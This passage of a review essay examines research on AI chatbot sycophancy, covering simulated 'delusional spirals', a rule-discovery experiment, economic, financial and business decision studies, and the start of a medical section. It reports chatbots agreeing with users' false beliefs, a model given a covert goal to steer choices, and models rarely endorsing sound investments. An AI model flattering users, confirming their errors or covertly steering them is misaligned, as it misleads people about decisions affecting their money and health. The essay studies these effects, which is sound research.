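Each fact shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false answer, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral, she has to hear 12 more facts for it than against it. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of *π*. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (*π* = 0), where the settings imply a rate below 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher even at *π* = 0.1, and it reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic (*π*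 = 1). A comparison chatbot that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled people, but significantly less often than the sycophantic one at every value of *π* above zero.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a randomly chosen fact would support it 40% of the time. Because 64% is more than half, a user who leans toward the false opinion and always gets the true fact that best supports it tends to drift further toward it.

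United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", which the simulations contradict. Even under constant sycophancy, half of the users became sure of the true answer, though only by luck. The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper calls these users "ideal", but while they do their arithmetic perfectly, they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. It isn't very surprising, then, that it can mislead them.

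A harder test used informed users, who knew how the chatbot chose its replies and estimated *π* during the conversation. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among them. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the vertical axis for these users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unsuspecting users. The rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to detect. Informed users had more trouble with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because it is harder to notice that true facts have been selected.

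Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it flags is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows half of them are innocent.

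The comparison also shows that the danger is limited. The judge's beliefs are accurate, and an informed user's beliefs are accurate on average. Probability theory implies that someone who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate affects a great many people when a billion use the technology. Real users may also be worse than simulated ones at discounting a chatbot's agreement. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, the subjects of two widely reported cases, both kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

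It is uncertain how sycophantic real models are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues suggest a *π* of 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, although that benchmark tests how models respond to rebuttals. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Simulated users follow Bayes' rule because they are programmed to. To find out how people respond, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that Wason told 29 people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people got it right at their first attempt, and 21 eventually did. People mostly propose sequences that fit their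 current guess. Later researchers argued that this isn't necessarily biased, and it can be an efficient way to search. It fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because every sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule.

Batista and Griffiths let an AI choose the sequences instead. They recruited 557 people on Prolific, paid them $1.10 each and had them play against GPT-5.1, with "all three numbers must be even" as the hidden rule. Everyone saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They then did the same for two further sequences from the AI. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. System prompts created five arms:

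| Arm | How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% | Below +9.5 |
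| Confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The largest difference was between the random and default arms. People found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with default GPT-5.1, a gap of 23.6 points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). Chance is a poor explanation for that gap, although the comparison was exploratory. The preregistered comparison between the confirming and disconfirming arms came closest to testing the theory directly, but it was inconclusive. People did 5.7 points better with disconfirming sequences, as predicted, but the interval ran from 14.5 points in favour of disconfirming sequences to 2.9 points in favour of confirming ones (*p* = 0.143). People using default GPT-5.1 did 8.2 points worse than those using the disconfirming version, a difference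 that just reached significance on the preregistered one-sided test (*p* = 0.043).

Random sequences also did about twice as well as sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses, possibly because a contradiction can be too narrow. If someone guesses "increases by two", the AI might offer 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still rises in equal steps. This result comes from one puzzle, but it may be a reason to expect less from assistants that always challenge the user.

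The results for confidence were much clearer. Confirming sequences raised it by 9.5 points and disconfirming ones lowered it by 20.6, a difference of about one standard deviation. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. The default assistant raised confidence by a small but statistically significant 5.4 points, and its arm had the fewest people who were right. Confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random arm, which was mostly justified because about 70% of those people still had the wrong rule at the end.

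More people dropped out of the random arm, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming arm. If the people who dropped out had given up on the puzzle, the random arm's 29.5% discovery rate is too high. But even if 16.1% of the arm had left without a final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would have been about 25%, still four times the default rate.

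Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant suppressed discovery about as much as the confirming one. Their evidence for this similarity is weak because they counted any difference under 11.9 points as equivalent, and that margin is wider than the gap between the default and disconfirming arms. Nobody did the puzzle without an AI, so "suppressed" means only that discovery was lower than with random or disconfirming sequences.

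In the confirming arm, people became surer of wrong answers even though every sequence the AI gave them obeyed the true rule. The effect of flattery was less clear. The agreeable assistant praised people's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the rate with the default assistant. Each arm had only about 100 people, so that difference could easily be chance.

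## Choices across thirty economic decisions

Guessing a hidden rule about even numbers is a narrow test of advice, and few people care which rule turns out to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 30 decisions, from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. They adapted the tasks from *Behavioral Attenuation*, in which Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) found that people respond too weakly to the facts of a problem when it has a right answer. Enke and colleagues had crowd-sourced 20 of their experiments from leading experts. Conlon and Schwardmann used all but one of the existing tasks, so they had little room to pick ones that would favour a particular result.

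The researchers recruited US adults on Prolific in March 2026. Each person did ten tasks, which took about an hour in total. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could have real consequences, because a computer picked one of each person's ten tasks at the end and carried out the decision. The other six tasks were hypothetical, such as deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

### The dictator game from start to finish

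In one task, a version of the dictator game, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever she sends, but there is a 10% chance that the doubled money is lost, so the stranger receives an average of $1.80 for each dollar sent. How much she should send depends on how generous she wants to be.

She answers two questions to show that she understands the rules, then says whether she leans towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". A computer then assigns her to no chat, the baseline assistant or the more sycophantic one. If she gets a chat, the prewritten opening message mentions that the money might get lost but leaves out the 10% figure, so the assistant has that figure only if she types it in. The assistant might point out that sending money increases the total she and the recipient get, or that keeping it avoids the risk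 of losing it.

After the chat, she moves a slider to any amount between $0 and $3. She then reports how sure she is and guesses what other participants did. People in the no-chat arm move the slider right after giving their initial leaning.

### Whether choices moved apart

If agreeable advice pushes people further the way they were already going, generous people should become more generous after a chat and stingy people stingier, so the gap between them should widen. In an invented example, people leaning towards sending a substantial amount send $2.00 on average without a chat and $1.90 with one, while the others send $0.50 without a chat and $0.70 with one. The gap narrows from $1.50 to $1.20.

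Conlon and Schwardmann call a wider gap divergence and a narrower one convergence. To combine tasks measured in dollars, gallons and percentages, they divide each choice by its standard deviation in the no-chat arm. They then estimate

choice = *α* + *β*₀ Up + *β*₁ (*T* × Up) + *β*₂ (*T* × Down) + *ε*,

where Up is 1 for people leaning towards the higher option, Down is 1 for people leaning towards the lower one, *T* is 1 for people who had a chat and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The gap without a chat is *β*₀. A chat changes the choices of the two groups by *β*₁ and *β*₂, so it changes the gap by *β*₁ − *β*₂. In the invented example, that is −$0.10 − $0.20 = −$0.30.

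| Change compared with no chat, in SD | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning towards the higher option | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| People leaning towards the lower option | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to +0.04 |

Without a chat, the two groups were 1.03 SD apart, so the baseline assistant closed about a fifth of the gap, even though it gave more arguments for people's leanings than against them. The more sycophantic assistant left the gap about the same, and the interval rules out a widening of more than 0.04 SD. But the extra agreement, which came from one added sentence in the prompt, removed most of the narrowing. The 0.18 SD difference between the two assistants is far too large to be due to chance.

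Results for the more sycophantic assistant also depended on the underlying model, which Conlon and Schwardmann assigned at random. With GPT-4o, the added sentence made little difference, and the gap still narrowed by 0.12 SD. With the newer GPT-5.2, the gap narrowed by 0.26 SD without the sentence and widened by 0.05 SD with it, though that widening is small enough to be due to chance. The average of −0.03 SD combines the sycophantic assistant's results for the two models.

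In the baseline arm, the two groups moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the average choice barely changed, and a study that compared only averages could miss these shifts. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used another version of the dictator game, in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Only those who received advice stated a preference beforehand, so the design can't show whether advice made the donations of generous and stingy people more similar.

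### How general the narrowing was

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the narrowing was at least marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). The coffee task was the only one where the gap widened at that threshold. If chats had no effect on any task, chance would produce one or two such results in each direction, so the coffee result could be chance, but ten narrowings are hard to explain that way.

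About a third of the average narrowing depends on how Conlon and Schwardmann scored three of the thirty tasks. In these three, people chose between two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who was already going to cooperate can't cooperate any more than that, so anything that unsettles people tends to show up as narrowing. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about which option was right instead of their choices, the overall narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 SD, which is still well above zero.

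The experiment found no significant differences between moral and non-moral tasks, complex and simple ones, or several other pairs of categories. Some categories contain few tasks, so this is limited evidence that they are similar. In moral tasks, which include sharing money and contributing to a group fund, the baseline assistant narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.07 SD, but the confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. The more sycophantic assistant widened the gap by an estimated 0.08 SD, which is also compatible with no effect. The experiment gives good evidence about the average of its 30 tasks but much weaker evidence about moral choices.

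A mistake in the carbon-offset task had little effect on the results. The buttons for stating a leaning linked a higher payment to caring less about the offset instead of more. Almost nobody noticed, and most participants seem to have followed the wording as written. Dropping the task makes the narrowing slightly larger, at 0.24 SD.

### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to forecast the result, recruiting them through the mailing lists of groups that study experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly predicted that the baseline assistant would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow by at least as much as it did. Forecasts were similar across fields and levels of seniority. The survey closed in April 2026, a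 month before Conlon and Schwardmann released the first version of their paper.

The 110 experts who went on to forecast individual tasks predicted an average widening of 0.08 SD, with more widening in moral tasks than in others. An accurate answer gave them a chance of winning a $100 gift card. The wording may have influenced them, since telling people to assume that an assistant is sycophantic draws their attention to its slant and away from anything useful it might say. Many of those who did forecast narrowing seem to have expected it for a different reason, that flattery would backfire by making people suspicious. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the ordinary assistant would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing.

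### Less extreme choices and better ones

A narrower gap doesn't mean that people chose better. If a generous person sends less after a chat and a stingy person sends more, their choices become more alike, but we can't say either choice improved because there is no correct amount to send. People who dislike risk should also invest differently from people who enjoy it, so advice that made them invest alike could leave both worse off.

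Convergence can do harm even when there is a right answer. In the tax task, a worker earns $50,000 and owes 10% federal tax on the first $20,000, 20% on the rest and 5% state tax on everything. The worker therefore owes $2,000 + $6,000 + $2,500 = $10,500. Suppose one participant gets this right, another estimates $16,500, and a chat leads them both to answer $15,000. They now agree, but their average error has risen from $3,000 to $4,500.

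Accuracy therefore has to be tested separately, which Conlon and Schwardmann did with the seven tasks they class as objective. Besides the tax bill, these include forecasting a company's earnings from a formula, splitting a shopping budget and judging which of two bags a marble came from. They measured the size of each person's error, again in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

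| Change in error compared with no chat | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | −0.12 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Allowing for differences between people and tasks | −0.12 SD | −0.04 SD |

The baseline assistant reduced errors by 0.12 SD in both analyses. This modest gain is the experiment's most direct evidence that an ordinary, somewhat agreeable assistant can improve decisions.

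In the simple comparison, the more sycophantic assistant kept about four-fifths of that gain, and its 0.10 SD improvement over no chat was statistically significant. The improvement was only 0.04 SD in the second analysis, which uses fixed effects to remove stable differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.14 to +0.05, where negative values mean improvement). The difference between the two assistants isn't significant at the 5% level in either analysis.

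Fixed effects made the estimates slightly less precise here, though they often do the opposite, because the average participant did only two or three objective tasks and the analysis has to drop anyone who did just one. There is no strong reason to prefer either figure. The data make it unlikely that people were much less accurate with the more sycophantic assistant than they would have been alone, but do not show whether they lost most of the benefit of an ordinary assistant.

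For the 23 remaining tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann treat people's greater certainty after a baseline chat as a sign that the chat helped them. Certainty is a doubtful measure of quality, because it rose even more after chats with the more sycophantic assistant, which stated fewer facts.

### Why an agreeable assistant drew people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline assistant was slanted but raised enough points people hadn't considered to make up for it. Somebody leaning towards investing in shares has probably already thought about the higher returns, so one remark about a bad year may affect her more than another remark about growth. To test this, they compared baseline conversations to see which features went along with a wider or narrower gap.

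| Feature of a baseline conversation | Associated change in the gap |
|---|---|
| One more consideration that supports the leaning | +0.32 SD |
| One more consideration that opposes it | −0.24 SD |
| One more checkable fact | −0.09 SD |
| The assistant states the right answer (objective tasks only) | −0.60 SD |
| One more question from the assistant | 0.00 SD |
| One more minute of chat | 0.00 SD |

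The pattern fits the researchers' explanation. Choices were closer together where the assistant had supplied opposing considerations, facts or the right answer, while its questions made no detectable difference. When the researchers analysed the share of supporting considerations, agreement and flattery together, the share of supporting considerations predicted the gap between choices best and flattery predicted it worst. This suggests that the substance of the advice mattered more than its manner. They found no sign that supportive remarks made opposing ones easier to accept.

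These comparisons are correlational, because nobody assigned the number of facts or considerations at random. A participant's existing doubts may have led her both to ask about the drawbacks, and so hear more of them, and to move towards the middle. The assistant's replies to the fixed opening messages avoid this problem, and the gap did narrow less in tasks where those replies were more supportive. But the tasks also differ in many other ways that could explain this.

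The random assignment of the two assistants helps check whether participants' own doubts explain the correlations. Among baseline conversations, the gap was 0.12 SD wider when the supporting share was 10 percentage points higher. The added sentence in the prompt raised the share by 15 points, which would widen the gap by 0.19 SD if the same pattern held. The actual difference between the two arms was 0.18 SD. The match could be partly luck, since the sentence also changed flattery and the number of facts, but it would be surprising if participants' doubts explained most of the correlations.

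The same two arms help to rule out other explanations. The three extra minutes that a chat gives people to think don't seem to explain the moderation, because chats with the more sycophantic assistant lasted just as long and had no such effect. Errors shrank, whereas they should have grown if chats merely confused people and made their answers more random. The baseline assistant also didn't seem moderate only by contrast with its more flattering counterpart. The narrowing was already 0.18 SD in people's first five tasks, and the difference from the 0.24 SD in their last five could easily be due to chance.

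After baseline chats, people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.29 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for people who used it less often. Frequent users may have learned to discount an assistant's agreement, as rational users do in the models. They may also pay more attention to its advice or ask it better questions. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because people chose for themselves how often to use AI.

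### How far the results reach

People had little to lose in these tasks. In the portfolio task, they divided $1,000 between savings and a share fund, but the payout was the portfolio's value divided by 350, or about $3. In another task, waiting a week for $2 earned 4 cents in interest. With so little at stake, people may follow advice more readily than they would about a house or a career, or they may put less effort into questioning it.

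Participants also had little attachment to the leanings that the assistant supported. Each person had read about the decision a few minutes earlier and picked one of two buttons. The van buyer may have wanted a van for years and told his friends about it, which would give him more reason to seek agreement and ignore an unwelcome insurance bill. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices tied to people's identity, and few of their tasks involve such choices.

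The chats were too short for the feedback over dozens of rounds that drives the simulated delusional spirals. The limits on time and reply length could also have made the assistants less helpful than usual, since they had little room for calculations and often lacked the exact numbers. A small bonus for staying engaged and on topic may have had the opposite effect, by making participants more attentive than people who consult a chatbot on their own.

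The experiment has no candid assistant, so it can't show how much more accurate people would have been with one. The MIT study that LaMontagne describes may come closer to showing this, because the researchers plan to measure decision quality at different levels of sycophancy, as well as how far opinions shift.

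## Financial and business decisions

Slanted financial advice predates chatbots. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers with different investment portfolios. Some reflected a mistake that suits an adviser's interests, such as chasing funds that have recently done well. Others ran against those interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that benefited the advisers. They encouraged return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had well-diversified, low-fee portfolios.

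A sycophantic adviser would have praised those cheap portfolios, and the clients would have been better off. The human advisers have incentives that steer clients towards funds with high fees and commissions, according to *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry* by ideas42, an organisation that helped to run the study. But an agreeable chatbot would approve of bad portfolios as well as good ones. Because the auditors weren't real clients, the study recorded what advisers recommended but couldn't measure losses from following their advice.

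### How far advice moves money

Bad advice does harm only if people act on it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far people do so with 400 South Korean employees who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could then revise their choice. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed. The GPT-4 Turbo portfolio favoured risky products with high past returns, while the GPT-4o portfolio was more cautious and more diversified.

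About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. If the bold recommendation had put 60% into high-risk products and the cautious one 20% (invented figures), the two groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart. 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

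The advice changed how much risk people took, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios did not detectably differ. The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of expected return relative to risk, is a portfolio's expected return above a safe rate divided by its volatility.

Choi and colleagues fixed both recommendations in advance, so neither was chosen to agree with the person who saw it. An agreeable assistant might instead recommend the bold portfolio to bold investors and the cautious one to cautious investors. If both groups followed the advice as closely as the employees in the study did, the gap between their investments would be wider than if everyone had seen the same recommendation, by 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios. The gap would widen less if investors discounted advice that suited them, as users do in Conlon and Schwardmann's model.

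No pension portfolio is right for everyone, which makes it hard to say whether advice improved these choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem with an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which one option was always worse. Participants first decided how much to put into an index fund each period, then picked one of two providers. Both providers tracked the same virtual index, but one charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final balance. An investor who pays in *x* each period ends up with

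(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × (a factor that depends only on the market),

where *β* is the charge for each purchase and *α* is the share of the final balance that the provider keeps. Suppose provider A charges $1 and 4%, while provider B charges $4 and 1%. For someone who invests $50 each period, A gives 49 × 0.96 = 47.04 and B gives 46 × 0.99 = 45.54, so A is better. At $200, the figures are 191.04 and 194.04, so B is better. The two providers break even at $100. Since the market multiplies both figures by the same factor, the better provider stays better whether prices rise or fall.

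A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the providers, which the computer had picked at random. Compared with people who got no advice, the share choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. In another arm, investors learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and it influenced them just as much. Users in the economic models protect themselves by discounting a slant they know about, but these investors don't seem to have done so.

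The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than human advisers who had no financial training and earned a commission if the investor picked their assigned provider. Its effect was 9.9 points larger than theirs when promoting the better provider and 13.6 points larger when promoting the worse one. The gap was smaller but remained when Greubel and colleagues used people who said they worked as financial advisers.

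These effects come from persuasion, and they probably overstate how much agreement alone would change a choice. An agreeable chatbot would promote the provider the investor already preferred, which he would often have picked anyway. The chatbot could still harm him by stopping him from checking the fees.

### Whether assistants warn enthusiastic investors

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether AI models will disagree with an investor who is excited about a fraudulent scheme. The study used 3,360 conversations with seven models about twelve investments, some sound, some risky and some fraudulent. It measured the models' replies, not what investors did with their money. In half the conversations the user began by asking for an honest assessment, and in the other half the user was already enthusiastic about the investment.

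The models warned about fraudulent schemes about as strongly after the enthusiastic opening as after the neutral one, averaging 4.64 and 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 5. When the user then pushed back, for example by citing his own research or other people's success, GPT-4o mini's average warning score fell by 2.33 points and Llama's by 0.79, while Claude's and Gemini's rose slightly. A model switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

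For comparison, 1,201 people played the adviser. They endorsed the fraudulent schemes 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did. But the models also endorsed sound investments, such as a fund tracking the S&P 500, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Endorsing fewer investments overall may partly explain why the models never endorsed a fraud, but they also distinguished frauds from sound investments, since they gave almost no warnings about the sound ones.

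Several of these models are now old, and GPT-4o mini did much worse under pressure, which shows how much the result depends on the model. Fraud is also unusually easy to object to. A scheme that promises 40% a year with no volatility is a clear warning sign, while the van buyer's estimate of $8,000 in rent is only optimistic. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence that models tend to side with the user on ordinary economic choices.

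A model can also reinforce a mistake without deferring to the user. In four studies, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (*Biased echoes*, 2025) found that investment advice from language models increased five kinds of portfolio risk: too much money in one region, too much in one sector, trend-chasing, too much active investment and high fees. Attempts to remove the biases only partly worked. Three of the five resemble what human advisers encouraged in the study by Mullainathan and colleagues, although commissions don't explain them here. If an investor likes fashionable technology shares and the model recommends them to everyone, its advice will match his view without any sycophancy. Telling the model to be candid may not help him, because its candid advice has the same bias.

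Stanford's business school describes a simulation with more encouraging results for saving. Researchers sent questions written by real people to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then had virtual people follow the advice over a lifetime. The advice nudged them towards habits economists recommend, such as spending less during their working years and saving for hard times. Real people may follow such advice only partly, as the Korean employees did.

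### Correcting a mistaken belief

Many people hold mistaken financial beliefs that an agreeable assistant could easily confirm, such as that real estate is always a safe investment or that commission-free trading costs nothing. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked US adults to rate their agreement with ten such statements from −100 to 100, without saying that the statements were wrong. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. In the second of three studies, participants then completed one of four randomly assigned activities and rated the statement again.

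| Activity | Change in belief compared with the last group | Share whose belief grew by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI told to change their mind | −49.1 points | 8.3% |
| Chatting with an AI told to stay neutral | +2.4 points | 27.6% |
| Writing out their own reasons | +0.8 points | 19.6% |
| Defining financial terms | | 10.8% |

The chatbot instructed to change people's minds had a very large effect, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Ross and colleagues dropped people who sent fewer than three relevant messages from that group but not from the others. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of each of the others. If the missing people had changed no more than those who defined financial terms, the effect would shrink from 49 points to about 37, which is still large.

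The neutral chatbot barely changed the average belief, but it strengthened the misconception in more than a quarter of the people who used it. Others must have become less convinced, so the chat seems to have had a more mixed effect than the paper's statement that undirected conversations "actively entrench misconceptions" suggests.

Eric So, one of the researchers, has cited sycophancy as one reason ordinary chatbots correct so little. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports his remark that these chatbots often reinforce what users believe. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the prompt told its neutral chatbot to "maintain neutrality" and to help people reflect without changing their minds in any particular direction. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and might have corrected more people, or flattered more of them.

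Ross and colleagues also found that the model, GPT-4o, was factually unreliable. They asked it five times how much it agreed with each statement, and its average answer supported several of the misconceptions. A model that has a fact wrong can confirm a user's error even if it has no tendency to agree with users. The persuasive chatbot avoided this problem because its prompt included reasoning from finance professors, so its advantage comes from both having better information and disagreeing with users.

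That chatbot was also designed to challenge people rather than to be candid with them. Its instructions were to make people believe the opposite of whatever statement they had endorsed. This helped them only because all ten statements were misconceptions.

The corrections seemed to last. In the first study, beliefs were still weaker ten days later, although only 41% of participants came back. In the third, answers pitched below people's level of financial knowledge corrected the belief by 29 points less than answers pitched at their level, and people rated the simpler answers less convincing. None of the three studies recorded whether anyone changed an investment.

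### A business mentor in Kenya

The best field evidence on business advice comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Their businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The study randomly assigned 322 of them to receive free use of an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and the other 318 to receive business training guides. The guides were meant to ensure that merely being in a programme couldn't explain a difference between the groups, but only one owner later mentioned using them.

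Owners could ask the mentor anything about their business. One coffee seller asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay. The mentor replied with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on one. Otis and colleagues warned users that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to adopt. Over the study, the average owner in the mentor group sent 17 messages and received about 24 suggestions.

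The researchers surveyed everyone four times in the two months after the mentor's launch, and 97% answered all four. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single index and, as preregistered, compared businesses that had started above and below the median.

| Businesses | Effect of the mentor | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
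| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 | |
| Initially weaker | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Initially stronger | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The mentor had no detectable effect on average. Weaker businesses did 0.09 SD worse with it, which matters more than it sounds because they earned so little to begin with. The gain for stronger businesses is less certain because its interval includes zero. The difference between the two groups was 0.27 SD. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a difference of over 0.20 SD and a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses. Otis and colleagues had planned to test three splits, by performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. The difference by performance remains significant after correcting for the three tests (*p* = 0.03).

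Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A statistical model trained on their messages could not distinguish the two groups better than chance. But they acted on different advice. Weaker owners with the mentor were about 12 percentage points more likely than weaker owners without it to mention offering discounts or advertising, which can lose money if sales don't rise enough. Stronger owners described changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

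This explanation is plausible, but it came from exploring the text after the results were known. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues instead suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The owners also reported their own revenue and profit, and two months is a short time to judge a change such as a new product line.

Like most field trials of AI, this one varied only whether people had access to the AI, so it can't isolate the effect of agreement. The mentor's instructions don't mention agreement, and many questions didn't include a plan it could approve, such as those about how to keep better track of stock, so it may have had few opportunities to flatter people.

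Users can still find agreement in a list of suggestions. An owner who already wants to cut prices will probably see discounts among two dozen ideas, and may treat this as expert support. A candid assistant that knew his margins could have told him that the discount would lose money. Nobody tested whether weaker owners picked ideas they already favoured, which would have required asking about their preferences before they got the mentor.

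A smaller trial had a more favourable result for AI in business, though it tested practice rather than advice. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) compared 36 students who practised with an AI system called Vantage with 16 who did not. The students who used Vantage scored an average of 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the control group, a difference that just reached significance (*p* = 0.047). With only 16 people in the control group, a few unusual plans could have changed the result. The trial also varied only whether students had the AI, not how agreeable it was.

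### Agreeableness with money at stake

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have varied an assistant's agreeableness while people's own savings or businesses were at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest, but their payouts were a few dollars. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, included financial decisions and asked people to commit money after talking to a model. However, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, so it was steering people towards a particular choice regardless of what they already thought.

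In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which had up to £97 at stake, ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It also seems to have adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

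The agreement could have been harmful even though it had no detectable effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These results are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts about the charity, which could have offset any effect of its agreement.

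## Medical decisions by patients and clinicians

A woman with a sudden, severe headache might suspect something serious but stay in bed instead of going to hospital because a chatbot wrongly tells her it is a migraine. Or she might stay in bed because she thinks the cause is stress and the chatbot agrees. Only the second case can be sycophancy, and only if the chatbot would have given a better answer had she not mentioned stress.

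When wrong advice contradicts a patient's suspicion, she may notice the disagreement and call a doctor to settle it. She gets no such warning when the model endorses a wrong suspicion. Tests of medical knowledge can also miss this kind of error, because they usually give the model a case without the patient's own opinion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 90 of 100 such cases right, but that 30 of 100 patients arrive with a wrong idea and the model agrees with half of them. It will misadvise at least 15 patients, rather than the 10 expected from the test.

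### Members of the public with a chatbot

In the largest experiment on patients' decisions, people benefited little from using chatbots that could produce the right answers themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults on Prolific in 2024 and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

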